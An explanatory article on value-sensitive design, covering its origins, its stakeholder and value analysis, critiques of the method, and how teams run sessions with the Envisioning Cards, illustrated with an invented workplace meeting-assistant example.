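# Value-sensitive design and the Envisioning Cards: the method, its critics and its use for AI systems

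## What value-sensitive design is and where it came from

Value-sensitive design (VSD) is a method for addressing human values systematically throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed it since the 1990s, mostly at the University of Washington in Seattle. The early projects dealt with computer systems. Later ones, many by other researchers, have dealt with heart implants, wastewater treatment and wind farms. Designers who follow the method consider both the people who will use a product and those who will never use it but whose lives it changes.

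An early project on office windows involved both groups. Psychologists had found that surgical patients recovered better when their window looked out on trees rather than a brick wall. A team at the University of Washington wanted to know whether live video could provide some of the same benefits to people in offices without windows. The team pointed a high-definition camera at a public plaza with a fountain and showed the video on a large plasma screen in an office. This gave the office worker a view, but it also showed people crossing the plaza without their knowledge.

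The researchers next surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza and interviewed 30 at length, as Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2006) recount in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. More women than men worried about invasion of privacy, and the gap remained whether the screen was nearby or in Tokyo, and whether one person or millions watched it. The researchers also asked some of the same questions of people who had sat in front of the screen. Men on the plaza were more often concerned than men at the desk, while women's concern did not differ between the two positions. An experiment confined to the office would have collected heart rates and creativity scores but given the researchers no reason to question the passers-by.

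### Stakeholders and values

In VSD, the office worker is a direct stakeholder, someone who interacts with the technology, and the passer-by is an indirect stakeholder, someone who is affected by it without using it. The standard example is a hospital's record system. Doctors, nurses and insurers use it, but the patients whose records it holds usually do not. When Friedman and her colleagues adopted the word "stakeholder" in the 1990s, designers spoke almost entirely of "users", which excludes such patients.

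Direct and indirect stakeholders are roles, so one person can hold each at different times. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, give the example of a police officer whose patrol car carries a video camera. The officer is a direct stakeholder while on duty, but becomes an indirect stakeholder if the camera in a colleague's car records the officer on an evening walk.

The definition of "value" has changed over the years. In 1997 Friedman limited it to matters of human welfare and justice, excluding, for example, a preference for tea over soda. By 2006 it had widened to "what a person or group of people consider important in life", with examples that included friendship, clean air and morning tea. The current definition is still broad, covering whatever is "important to people in their lives", but it again emphasizes ethics and morality.

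A system can be easy to use and still conflict with people's values. In 2006 Friedman and colleagues borrowed an example from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, who imagined a computer system that checks claims for unemployment benefit by asking applicants many personal questions and looking for inconsistencies. Even if the system scored well on every usability test, some people would find it unacceptable because it intrudes on applicants' privacy.

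The definition does not specify which moral theory to apply. Friedman and Hendry leave that choice open on purpose, since philosophers are unlikely to settle their disagreements soon and engineers cannot wait. Aimee van Wynsberghe has used the method with an ethics of care, for robots in health care, and Mary Cummings has used it with just war theory. Because of this openness, the philosopher Philip Brey (2009) classes VSD as an approach within computer science rather than ethics. Some moral philosophers consider the openness a defect, because such a broad definition gives no basis for ranking values. Other critics object that the definition still assumes too much agreement between cultures.

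### Origins and editions

By the early 1990s, personal computers and the internet had spread computing from universities and large companies to homes and schools. Four research communities were already studying what this meant for human values. Computer ethicists, most of them philosophers, applied moral theory to computers, and researchers in social informatics documented what happened after organisations installed them. Neither community offered engineers much guidance on what to build. The other two communities, computer-supported cooperative work and participatory design, did design systems, but for the workplace. Computer-supported cooperative work concerned tools for small groups of professionals, while participatory design grew up in Scandinavia, where unions were strong and laws gave workers a say. Friedman and Hendry present value-sensitive design (VSD) as filling the remaining gap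 with a design method for any value and any setting. This is the founders' own account of the field, and it describes the neighbouring communities as they stood around 1990.

Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn had begun this work in 1992 with a paper on human agency and responsible computing. Two publications in 1996 then gave the work a problem to address and a name. In "Bias in Computer Systems", Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum classified unfairness in software by its source. Pre-existing bias comes from society, through institutions or the attitudes of the people who build a system. Technical bias comes from the limits and workings of the technology. Emergent bias appears only when real people use the system, for instance in a setting its designers did not foresee. Designers can catch the first two kinds by checking a system before release, but such a check may well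 miss emergent bias.

The other publication was Friedman's article "Value-Sensitive Design" in *Interactions*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Friedman and her colleagues had considered "value-centred" and "value-based" design but dropped both because the labels suggested that values would override every other technical consideration. They wanted a method that engineers could use alongside the ones they already had. An edited book, *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, followed in 1997. According to its page at CSLI Publications, the book starts from the premise that system designers "necessarily impart social and moral values", whether or not they believe that technology is neutral.

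In May 1999, Friedman, Nissenbaum and the computer scientists Edward Felten, Jonathan Grudin and Terry Winograd set out a research agenda at a workshop in Washington, DC, funded by the US National Science Foundation. Their report appeared the same year. A second workshop, in Seattle in 2000, drew nearly 30 people. By then Friedman and Kahn had joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington and founded a laboratory for the method.

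Around 2000 the group made two decisions that still shape the literature. It chose not to specialise in one value, such as privacy, or in one technology, because it expected that trying the method on very different problems would reveal its blind spots sooner. It also decided to argue for the method by building things with it, to answer sceptics who thought that engineers could not design for values. Working artefacts were an effective reply to those sceptics, but they are weaker evidence on whether teams that use VSD produce better technology than comparable teams that do not, because a finished artefact comes with no comparison group.

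The 2006 chapter by Friedman, Kahn and Borning was the first full statement of the method. It combines three case studies with practical advice on using the method, and was reprinted in 2008 and 2013, according to the Value Sensitive Design Lab's publications list. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) collected 14 techniques that researchers had invented or substantially adapted for value-sensitive design. The 2019 book by Friedman and Hendry expanded the collection to 17 and added reports from ten fields of application.

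MIT Press published a second edition of the book on 7 April 2026. The Value Sensitive Design Lab puts the new material at 40 per cent. Much of it is for teaching: eight instructional studios, which are hands-on exercises for classrooms and professional training, and 16 of the Envisioning Cards to use in them. The number of application fields rises to 13 and the number of methods to 22. The five additions are:

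- data statements, which document the language data behind a system;
- Diverse Voices, a way for underrepresented groups to improve draft technology policy;
- the value hierarchy, a diagram that links values to design requirements;
- Metaphor Cards, a toolkit for designing through metaphors;
- Security Cards, for brainstorming about threats to a system's security.

Most of these are older than the edition. Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington released the Security Cards in 2013. In 2017 the Value Sensitive Design Lab issued the Metaphor Cards and the university's Tech Policy Lab issued the Diverse Voices guide. Friedman and the linguist Emily Bender published data statements in 2018. According to the bookseller Adlibris's page for *Value Sensitive Design, second edition*, the new theoretical material includes an account of VSD as a "formative theory" and an explanation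 of its three kinds of investigation, with robots in health care as the example. The label "formative" is consistent with what the founders wrote in 2017, that theory and method reshape each other as people use them.

### The interactional stance

Designing for values makes sense only if design has some influence on what a technology does to people. Two views would make this effort misplaced. According to the endogenous view, values are built into a device and take effect wherever it goes, so an engineer who held this view would have no reason to study how people use a product. According to the exogenous view, the device is neutral and society alone decides what comes of it, which would give an engineer no reason to worry about the product's features.

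The founders of VSD reject both and take what they call an interactional stance. A technology's features make some values easier to support and others harder, while the goals of the people using it determine what happens. A screwdriver is made for turning screws and can also pry things open or dig up weeds, but it works poorly as a ladle or a pillow. A shared online calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail makes it easy to hold staff to account and hard for them to keep anything private, whatever the firm that installs it intends.

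Borning's group faced a larger version of the problem in UrbanSim, a simulation that predicts how a city will grow over 20 years or more under different policies. A simulation cannot make a planning process democratic, but one that represents only car traffic puts residents who want walkable neighbourhoods at a disadvantage, because they cannot use it to test their proposals. The group therefore had to consider modelling walking, which requires a much finer spatial grid than car traffic does.

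The founders' wording on this has shifted. In 2006 Friedman and colleagues denied that values are inscribed into technology, whereas Friedman and Hendry allow that features can embody values "at least to some extent". The two statements are compatible, but neither provides a way to measure the extent. A team has to find out in each case how much depends on the features and how much on the users, and to keep checking after release, because different groups will use the same product for different purposes. The stance also allows a team to recommend building nothing. For example, if a brand of electronic voting machine cannot provide a reliable chain of custody, a design team may do best to recommend a return to paper.

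### Three kinds of investigation

VSD divides the work into three kinds of investigation. A conceptual investigation analyzes who is affected, which values are at stake, and what those values mean in the case at hand. An empirical investigation studies the people affected, through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. A technical investigation studies how features of a technology support or hinder values, or produces new features that support them. Both empirical and technical investigations may involve testing a product, but they differ in whether they examine the people around the product or the product itself.

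A three-year project on web browsers, begun in 1999, was the first to use all three thoroughly. It studied cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser to recognise a visitor. A US government report in 2000 found that 59 per cent of websites collecting identifying information neither told visitors nor asked their permission. In a poll the same year, 88 per cent of users said they wanted sites to ask.

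Friedman, Felten and their colleagues began by analysing the concept of "informed consent". Drawing on the ethics of research with human subjects, they broke it into five criteria. To be informed, a person needs disclosure of the likely benefits and harms, and comprehension of that disclosure. To consent, a person must act voluntarily, be competent to decide, and have a clear opportunity to agree or decline, with the option of withdrawing later.

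The researchers then used the criteria to evaluate five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, the leading browsers of the time. Users had gained more control over cookies since 1995, but in 1999 both browsers still accepted every cookie by default, and neither gave users information about the harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. So the team redesigned Mozilla, an open-source browser related to Netscape. They added a sidebar that listed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise. Clicking an entry opened the controls for that cookie.

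In the empirical part, trials with users, the team found a problem that the five criteria did not cover. People who are constantly asked for consent grow numb to the requests and eventually accept or refuse by rote. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to its definition of informed consent, the value with which the project began.

The founders intend teams to move between the three investigations in this way, repeating them and using each to correct the others. Teams may begin with any of the three. In a 2009 critique, Le Dantec and colleagues took VSD to require starting with the conceptual investigation. Friedman and Hendry call this an error, since the studies of privacy in public places and of homeless young people began with empirical work, and a project on software for sharing computer code began with technical work. The misreading is understandable, because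 the practical advice from 2006 places identifying stakeholders and values in an "initial conceptual investigation", and many projects do begin that way.

### "Progress, not perfection"

No team can foresee everyone a product will affect or every way it will be used, so the founders' motto is "progress, not perfection". In 2017 Friedman and colleagues compared human values with the older criteria of reliability, efficiency and correctness. Engineers still aim for reliability even though no system is perfectly reliable, and by the same reasoning they should still design for human values even though no design satisfies all of them.

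There is also a psychological reason. *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026), from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, quotes Friedman on engineers who protest that they are not moral philosophers, have little time, and find the idea of moral imagination paralysing. Friedman and her colleagues "tried to lower the stakes" by giving these engineers tools they could use quickly and with confidence. In the same interview, Hendry advises writing working definitions of the values in question, which lets a team start work before it settles the philosophical questions.

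The motto sets no threshold for how much progress is enough, so a company that makes one small improvement can claim to have followed it. Yet the founders also wrote, in the 2017 survey, that values should count among the standards by which "systems may be judged poor and designers negligent". Judging a designer negligent requires a minimum standard, which the motto does not provide.

### The steps as a team would take them

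The practical advice from 2006 and 2017 is roughly the following sequence of steps. The example is an invented product, an assistant that records and summarises workplace meetings.

1. **Choose a starting point.** This can be a value, a technology or a context of use, whichever is most central to the work. The browser team started from informed consent. The makers of the invented assistant start from a technology.
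2. **State whose values drive the project.** The team separates the values that the project officially supports from the designers' own. Members of the UrbanSim group leaned towards environmental protection although the project had promised even-handedness, and they scheduled regular design reviews to keep the two apart.
3. **Identify the stakeholders.** An employee who asks the invented assistant for a summary is a direct stakeholder. A customer whom the meeting discusses is an indirect one.
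4. **List benefits and harms for each group.** Since almost anyone might count as an indirect stakeholder, priority goes to those whom the product affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat.
5. **Name and define the values at stake.** A harm to the customer's privacy points to privacy directly; other harms and benefits involve several values at once. The founders offer a list of common values as an aid, which critics dispute, and teams can also ask the people affected.
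6. **Look for conflicts.** A full record of a meeting helps to hold people to what they promised and makes it riskier to speak freely. The 2006 advice is to treat such a conflict as a constraint on the design, and only rarely as a choice of one value over the other.
7. **Design, test and revise.** The team turns its conclusions into features, studies how people respond, and keeps the system flexible enough to change when new conflicts appear after release.

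The Envisioning Cards, a deck of prompt cards by Friedman and colleagues, are most useful in the early steps. The steps are numbered only for convenience, and a team may need to go back to an earlier one. For example, if trials of the invented assistant showed that employees click through its recording notice without reading it, the team would have to return from step 7 to step 5 and ask again what consent to a recording requires.

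## Identifying who is affected and who gets a say

A team must first work out whom a technology will affect and decide which of those people to involve. Where it starts depends on what it already knows. In their 2017 survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues describe two projects with contrasting starting points. Jill Woelfer, David Hendry and their colleagues started with homeless young people and the value of safety, then moved to the design of mobile phones. Tamara Denning, Tadayoshi Kohno and their colleagues started with implanted heart devices and the patients who live with them, and soon turned to questions about values.

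### Whose values drive the project

Before listing stakeholders, the team carries out a value source analysis to distinguish the project's official values, the designers' own values and the values of the people the product will affect. A value is official if a sponsor, funder or public process has committed the project to it. Designers who separate these sources are less likely to assume that the product must support everything they care about.

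The procedure comes from UrbanSim, the simulation of land use and transport. In *Informing public deliberation*, Borning, Friedman and colleagues (2005) worked on its indicators, which are measures of what a simulation predicts, such as population density. The people who would argue over these results disagreed fundamentally, and some interest groups wanted economic development. The designers' environmental leanings could easily have influenced choices that looked technical, such as which indicator to program first. Friedman and Hendry report that the team therefore adopted a set of principles and a scheme for deciding the order of work, in addition to the regular design reviews. These safeguards don't help if designers fail to notice their own leanings or prefer not to admit them.

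For the invented meeting assistant, the sponsor might officially value productivity. An engineer might want to make meetings easier for deaf colleagues to follow, and the staff who will be recorded might care most about speaking freely. Once the team writes this down, it can see that nobody has promised to protect free speech in meetings and that someone will have to argue for it.

### Listing roles

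An urban planner who lives in the region that UrbanSim models is a direct stakeholder at work and an indirect one at home. Friedman and colleagues advise defining each role clearly and find that working through such awkward cases often improves the analysis.

A stakeholder's role can also change with the design. *Methods*, a University of Washington teaching guide, returns to the example of hospital records. Patients become direct stakeholders if the hospital lets them read their own records, while their relatives remain indirect ones. The guide also raises harder cases, such as when the patient is an adolescent or when relatives need the record in an emergency.

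Direct stakeholders are usually easy to identify. Friedman and Hendry describe two common kinds of indirect stakeholder. A bystander is near someone using the technology, like a bus passenger who has to listen to a stranger's phone call. A "human data point" is someone whose details are stored in a system they cannot access, like a driver whose number plate a street camera has recorded.

Friedman and Hendry also recommend looking for people who will use the product in ways its makers did not intend, such as employees who game a shared work system or a trusted insider who steals. They suggest considering groups outside the mainstream, including children, former prisoners and people who don't use technology. Considering these groups can improve the product for everyone else, since a phone's owner may well hand it to a child. Stakeholders may also be non-human, such as killer whales disturbed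 by boat noise.

In Daisy Yoo's stakeholder tokens method (2018), participants label a wooden peg doll for each stakeholder group they can think of, including those that projects usually leave out. They then arrange the dolls on a large sheet of paper and draw the relations between them. Central groups tend to go in the middle, and two groups in conflict may face away from each other with a broken line between them. Yoo used the dolls in a project on medical aid in dying. One suit of the Envisioning Cards also prompts teams to think about stakeholders.

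A list of stakeholders made in a meeting room is provisional. The method's founders advise checking it through interviews or other fieldwork, which may add roles or show that the team has misunderstood some already listed.

### Narrowing the list

A thorough list becomes too long to use. Friedman and Hendry concede that a new technology in principle affects all of humanity once a team counts energy use and supply chains. They advise listing as many indirect stakeholder groups as possible, then applying a rule of thumb that favours strongly affected groups and large groups that are somewhat affected. A moral issue strengthens a group's claim to inclusion, so a small group facing a serious injustice stays on the list. The rule gives no way to compare a grave harm to ten people with a slight harm to a million.

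The team records why it included each group. The founders say its reasons for leaving others out can be equally important, because they allow an outsider to challenge the decision. For each remaining role, the team then lists benefits and harms to individuals, society and the environment. If some people cannot take part because of their age, health or technical knowledge, the team looks for representatives from the same group or, failing that, for advocates.

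The table below applies these steps to the invented meeting assistant. Its entries are first guesses, which a real team would have to check with the people concerned.

| Role | Possible benefits | Possible harms | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who asks for a summary (direct) | Less note-taking; a record of what colleagues agreed | Acting on a mistake in the summary | Include: main user |
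| Manager who reads summaries of missed meetings (direct) | Faster oversight | Misjudging staff because of a poor summary | Include: has power over the people recorded |
| Speaker who never opens the assistant (indirect, human data point) | Credit for ideas | Remarks quoted out of context; fear of speaking | Include: strongly affected |
| Speaker whose accent the software handles badly (indirect, human data point) | A text to consult afterwards | Words wrongly attributed to the speaker | Include: small group, unfair harm |
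| Assistant who used to take the minutes (indirect) | Relief from routine work | Loss of hours or of the job | Include: strongly affected |
| Customer whom the meeting discusses (indirect, human data point) | Promises less easily forgotten | Confidential details stored without the customer's knowledge | Include: large group, moral issue |
| Employee who searches old transcripts to embarrass a rival (direct, unintended use) | None worth supporting | Harassment of colleagues | Design against the misuse |
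| Visitor whose voice carries through an open door (indirect, bystander) | None obvious | A stray remark on record | Set aside: rare and usually mild; review after trials |

The same employee may ask for a summary on Monday and sit silently through a recorded meeting on Tuesday, so a survey asking staff whether they liked the product would mix their interests as users with their interests as people being recorded. The table also lists the manager's faster oversight beside the speaker's fear of speaking, both of which come from the same recording, but it does not show which should count for more.

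### What changes when the role changes

Like the plaza study, two later projects obtained different information by turning from the obvious user to someone else.

OneBusAway tells bus riders when the next bus will arrive. Its makers were thinking of riders, and slides by Borning and Ferris list a "selfish" motive, since one developer has no car and takes the bus everywhere. Watkins (2011) found that riders without live information thought they had waited longer than they had, while riders with the information did not. Riders who could check it on a phone also spent less time waiting.

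The team then turned to VSD. Watkins, Ferris and colleagues (2013) explain in *Beyond Context-Sensitive Solutions* that transport design usually respects community values but focuses more on a project's physical surroundings than on the people it will affect. The stakeholder analysis, which began as a class project at the University of Washington, identified bus drivers as important indirect stakeholders. Drivers do not need the service to do their job but deal with the passengers who rely on it.

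Watkins, Borning and colleagues (2013), in *Attitudes of bus operators towards real-time transit information tools*, surveyed 253 drivers. On two separate questions, 93 and 91 per cent were positive or neutral about giving riders live information. Among tools that did not yet exist, support was highest for more help for blind and deaf-blind riders (89 per cent) and a way for riders to report problems such as graffiti or broken parts (88 per cent). Support was lowest for showing riders the service's past performance (66 per cent) and how full a bus was (61 per cent). A developer can use these figures to see which additions drivers are most likely to resist, which a study of waiting times could not show. The figures do not show that drivers and riders disagree.

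The other project concerned phone apps with which parents monitor teenagers. Before interviewing any families for *Parenting from the Pocket* (2010), Alexei Czeskis and colleagues wrote roughly 20 short stories to explore what such apps might do. In one that Friedman and Hendry reprint, a father secretly installs an app called PhoneTracker on his 14-year-old son's phone. He finds nothing alarming about his son but learns a great deal about the boy's best friend, whose parents don't know anyone is listening. The father wonders whether he is spying on the friend too.

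In their interviews, the researchers asked parents to answer first as the parent of a teenager with the app, and then as the parent of a teenager whose friend's family had it. The second position draws attention to people affected by the app who never chose it. An app that forwards a teenager's text messages also exposes whoever sent them, and one that photographs a reckless young driver may also photograph the passengers. The researchers then identified conditions under which such an app should not collect certain data.

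In another of their stories, the teenager controls the app. A 15-year-old who feels that a stranger is following her can send messages and photographs to a server called uSafe. It keeps them for six months and releases them only under a court warrant, so her parents cannot browse them. Both apps are invented, so they provide no evidence about how families behave, but comparing them shows how much of a design can depend on whom the team treats as the user.

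### Giving outsiders some control

A team can identify a group correctly and still give its members no influence. UrbanSim's designers tried to avoid this by turning some indirect stakeholders into direct ones. *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy* (Friedman, Borning and colleagues, 2008) describes how they recruited an environmental group, a county government programme that tracks local trends, and the state association of estate agents. Each organisation received its own web pages within the system, where it could explain which indicators mattered and how to read them. The environmental group, for example, wrote about urban sprawl and directed readers to the indicators for population density and the share of residents living in compact neighbourhoods.

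The designers kept these pages apart from the technical documentation, much as a newspaper separates its opinion pages from its news. They did not assume that any description is perfectly neutral, and pointed out that even the official titles of ballot initiatives in Washington State are often the subject of lawsuits. But they thought readers could benefit from knowing which pages mainly described an indicator and which argued for a policy.

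The designers judged equal co-design with everyone to be impractical because there were so many stakeholders and so much technical material, so they varied the organisations' power by task. An organisation had more control over its own pages than an equal partner would have had, but it could only recommend new indicators.

The designers wanted a range of political views, but they needed organisations willing to take part, and they preferred those that had already published their views on regional trends. They acknowledged that three organisations could not cover every concern. Their practical criteria favoured people who already had an organisation to speak for them, and residents without one remained indirect stakeholders.

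### Can a team find everyone?

Noëmi Manders-Huits, in *What Values in Design?* (2011), and Fahri Yetim, in *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design* (2011), both object that VSD has no systematic and comprehensive method for identifying stakeholders. Yetim starts from discourse ethics, a theory associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which holds that a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could accept it in open discussion. That discussion should include everyone affected, so someone must first identify them. UrbanSim's designers are open to this objection because they also drew on Habermas.

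To fill the gap, Yetim borrows a set of "boundary questions" from the systems theorist Werner Ulrich. They concern four matters, and a team asks each question twice, about how things are and about how they ought to be:

- **Motivation:** whose interests does the project serve, and whose should it serve?
- **Power:** who can change the decision, and who should be able to?
- **Knowledge:** whose expertise counts, and whose should count?
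- **Legitimation:** who speaks for people who are affected but not involved, and who should?

For the hypothetical meeting assistant, the team might answer the question about power by saying that the employer decides whether to record, but that each participant ought to have a say. The team then has a specific discrepancy to resolve. Yetim recommends repeating the questions as the project proceeds.

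Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that "there is no guaranteed way to identify a complete list of stakeholders", and they expect missing groups to emerge as the team moves between its investigations. This is a fair answer to the demand for a complete list, which Ulrich's questions cannot guarantee either. Asking who speaks for the person who used to take the minutes, for example, helps only if someone has already thought of that person.

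The objection is stronger when a team must choose among the groups it has found. Friedman and Hendry also concede that they have no principled framework for deciding whom to include or how to weigh one group's interests against another's. Two careful teams could therefore follow the method, consult different people and build different products, and the method would offer no way to judge which team had chosen better. Ulrich's questions do not settle this either, but a team that answers them has to defend its choice.

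Yetim adds that consultation before release is not enough, because a team cannot talk to everyone and people's views of a product change as they use it. UrbanSim's programmers had made its code easy to change, but in Yetim's view they had not given people a way to raise new concerns. Yetim wants tools for doing so built into the system. In the invented assistant, this could be a complaint form open to anyone on a recording, including people without an account.

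### The researcher's standpoint

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from inside the group. In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), Alan Borning, who helped found the laboratory, and Michael Muller argued that researchers too often write as an anonymous "we", so readers cannot tell who is making a judgement or what background that person brings to it. Researchers who paraphrase their interviewees may also present their own opinions as those of the participants. Borning and Muller asked researchers to describe themselves and quote participants directly. They also wanted projects to consider committing explicitly to co-design and sharing power.

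The founders accepted the advice about disclosure. In their 2017 survey, Friedman and her co-authors, including Borning, tell teams to state their "designer stance" at the outset. As an example, they quote a statement from a project in Rwanda on healing after the genocide. The team explains that the project originated at universities in the United States and Canada, that its Rwandan members are counsellors and interpreters experienced in working with survivors and perpetrators, and that the work is independent of the Rwandan government and the United Nations. Readers can use these details to judge what the team was likely to notice and what it might have missed.

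However, such a statement gives participants no authority. If the makers of the invented assistant disclose that they sell to employers, employees learn why the product favours managers but gain no way to change it. The founders have changed their position less on sharing power. The 2019 book describes resolving conflicts between values as "ultimately the responsibility of the designer".

### Unequal power

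Leaving the decision to designers assumes that they are free to make it. Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Ethics and Values in Design*, examined this assumption in 18 approaches to ethical design. They classed VSD as high in "designer agency", because it assumes that designers can identify the relevant values, prioritize strongly affected outsiders and carry out these decisions. They also classed it as weak in moral direction, because it lets designers choose among values and theories without committing them to a social goal.

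Designers may overestimate what they control. Suppose the makers of the invented assistant decide that any speaker may stop the recording. Even if their stakeholder analysis is correct, their sales department could remove the feature because employers want complete records.

Donia and Shaw contrast VSD with design justice, as set out by Sasha Costanza-Chock. Design justice starts from a commitment to heal and empower communities, and treats designers as part of the same unequal society as everyone else. But it also relies on designers to do much of the empowering, and Donia and Shaw rate it moderate on agency. None of the 18 approaches received a low rating, so overconfidence about designers is a problem for the whole field. Weak moral direction is more particular to VSD. It has a practical advantage, because a company can adopt the method without committing to a political programme, but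 it also allows the company to leave its own hierarchy unchanged.

Friedman and colleagues note that low-level employees, such as assembly-line workers, may have little control over a system that affects them, and they ask teams to make it as safe as possible for these employees to contribute. If the sponsor has endorsed fairness as an official project value, the team can cite it as a reason to hear from junior staff. But this protection depends on the sponsor, who is often the more powerful party. When VSD researchers met in Leiden in 2016 to plan the method's next decade, they listed power among its main unsolved problems. They acknowledged that many projects had simply trusted existing practices, policies and laws to support the right outcome.

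Diverse Voices is a more concrete response, although it was designed for policy documents rather than products. *Toward Inclusive Tech Policy Design* (2019), by Meg Young, Lassana Magassa and Batya Friedman, sets out the method. Organisers convene small panels of people from groups that policy writers tend to overlook and ask them to review a draft document. The panellists, as experts on their own experience, point out what the draft gets wrong or leaves out, and the organisers pass these criticisms to its writers in time for revision. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab tried this on papers about augmented reality and driverless cars.

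Serving on a panel takes far less time than joining a design team, so it is easier to hear from people with little time to spare. The makers of the invented assistant could ask panels of junior staff and of people whose speech the software handles badly to criticise a draft policy on recording. Panel members would need protection from reprisals, and the employer would still decide which of their proposed changes to accept.

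## Running a concept session with the Envisioning Cards

After listing the people its product might affect, a team has to work out how it might affect them. Designers tend to think about the buyer and the near future. Nathan, Friedman and colleagues (2008), in *Envisioning systemic effects on persons and society throughout interactive system design*, pointed out that interactive systems can change individuals, society and the natural environment well into the future, but that designers had few methods for thinking that far ahead. They proposed four "envisioning criteria": stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness.

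The Envisioning Cards turn these criteria into short exercises. Their makers attribute the narrow view partly to lack of time. In a statement that the Responsible Tech Design blog reproduces in *Envisioning Cards* (2022), they list questions that busy designers rarely reach: how a product will affect the user's family and neighbours, what it will do to the community if it becomes common, how people in a different culture will adapt it, and what happens to it once someone throws it away.

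Stakeholders and values are central to the rest of VSD, and the time criterion adds the years after launch. Pervasiveness, which concerns what happens when a technology becomes widespread, is less familiar. If one office records its weekly meeting, the staff can agree on house rules, and anyone who dislikes them can look for another job. But if every employer in the city records meetings, that person has nowhere else to apply. A test in a single office would not reveal this loss of choice.

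### What is in the deck

Batya Friedman, Lisa Nathan, Shaun Kane and John Lin published the first deck in 2011. It had 32 cards, four of them blank, and came with a sand timer and a booklet. Each of the four criteria had its own suit. In 2018 Daisy Yoo and colleagues added 13 cards in a fifth suit, multi-lifespan, for problems that people are unlikely to solve within one lifetime, such as healing after a genocide or regrowing an old forest.

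The second edition adds 13 cards to the original 32 but has 42 in total, because one blank card replaces four. Friedman, Nathan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Envisioning Cards* that they kept all the other existing cards and now include a single "Create your Own" card, which works for any suit. They also slightly reworded some cards and added non-human examples of stakeholders, such as humpback whales and oceans. Anyone can download and print the deck for free, or buy a printed set from the University of Washington's bookshop for $21. The licence does not allow people to sell copies or distribute altered versions.

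The front of a card has a title and a photograph. The photograph on Indirect Stakeholders shows a house at the foot of several wind turbines, whose residents live with the turbines whether or not they have any say in running them. The back has the suit and title along the top. Below them, the left column explains the idea and the right column sets a design activity. The explanation is usually 40 words or less, according to *Know-about, know-that, know-how* (Ballard, 2023), a doctoral dissertation by one of the second edition's makers. The activity has to be general enough for any product but specific enough to be useful, and Ballard found this the hardest part of writing new cards.

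According to Umbrello and Yoo (2021), the activities take 3 to 15 minutes, and engineers can start using the cards almost immediately, without the training that some other VSD methods require. Yoo helped make the deck, but readers can check the claim by trying a card. The VSD Lab's *About VSD* compares the deck to a pencil, a tool for almost any job, and contrasts it with specialised sets such as the Security Cards. There are also card sets for AI concepts, such as the one in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and Kawada, 2026).

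### The five suits

The stakeholders suit includes the Indirect Stakeholders card, which prompts a team to look for people in that role, and the Changing Hands card, which is about what happens when a system passes from one person to another. For example, the buyer of a second-hand phone might find the previous owner's photographs on it. A team that has already listed stakeholders thoroughly may get more from Changing Hands, because it draws attention to people who have no connection with the product until its first owner has finished with it.

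The time suit covers changes in how people use a product, and whether they use it at all. Reappropriation concerns uses that develop over the years, including ones the makers did not plan. Designers use Obsolescence to consider what happens once nobody supports the system, and The Long Now to imagine it at five-year intervals over 50 years of use. Choosing Not to Use is about the daily life of someone who deliberately goes without the product. If a car park accepts payment only through an app, for instance, a driver who refuses to install it has to park elsewhere. Designers can easily overlook this inconvenience, since people who avoid a product seldom take part in tests of it.

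Perceptions of a Value is a card in the values suit. Its title suggests that people may understand the same value differently. In the story about the PhoneTracker app, for example, a parent might see secret monitoring as part of caring for a child, while the child sees it as a lack of trust. A team can use the blank card for a value that the printed cards leave out.

The pervasiveness suit includes a card called Political Realities. Ballard describes how Friedman and Hendry used it in 2012, along with the cards Crossing National Boundaries and Environmental Sustainability, to examine cloud computing, in which companies store and process data on remote machines. One concern they raised was the electricity these machines consume. A customer who sees only a folder on a screen has little reason to think about this electricity, and the amount used becomes important only when many people use the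 service.

The multi-lifespan suit extends the timescale further. Future Stakeholders concerns people who are not yet born. Material Longevity is about how long a system's materials last, and its photograph shows ageing wood and steel. Pause concerns deliberate inaction as part of a design. It is useful wherever a team assumes that faster is better, even in a meeting about office software, where cards made with forests and genocide in mind may seem out of place.

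Ballard compared the deck with eight theoretical works on time and materials and found that it did not address power relations between stakeholders or how systems end. In The Long Now, for example, the system changes every five years but never shuts down. Ballard drafted eight further cards, including one on planning for a system's end and one on who would repair it. The second edition does not include them, but a team can use the blank card to add a missing topic.

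Ballard's procedure for writing a card is easy to copy. The writer states one idea briefly, adds an activity that applies it, and tries the draft on very different products, as Ballard did with an Amazon Alexa device and a mechanical pencil. For the invented meeting assistant, a home-made card on power might be called "Who Can Object?" The activity could be to list everyone in a meeting who would risk something by objecting to the recording, then change the design so that they don't have to object in public.

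### Choosing how to run a session

Before choosing any cards, the team needs a written concept that everyone accepts as the current version. Friedman and Hendry advise teams to work out early where they have the mandate to intervene and where they will need cooperation from others, such as employers or governments. The makers of the invented assistant can decide how long it keeps a recording, but not whether a manager punishes someone for what the recording contains. If they ignore this distinction, they may spend the session designing rules that only an employer could put in place.

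The team must then decide how to pick the cards. The *Envisioning Cards* page in the Everyday Ethics collection of design methods describes two main options. The team can draw a card at random, do its activity and draw another after making some progress. Or it can select cards that match the project's concerns, display them where everyone can see them and annotate them as the work goes on.

Drawing cards at random can raise subjects the team would not have picked, and nobody can accuse the facilitator of steering the discussion, but some cards will fit the product badly. Ballard thinks designers can generally act on a card in some way even if its idea is unclear to them or does not seem to apply. Choosing cards makes better use of a short meeting when the team already knows where its problems lie, but it also lets the team avoid them. For example, a team that is proud of its privacy controls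 may choose cards that lead to more discussion of privacy.

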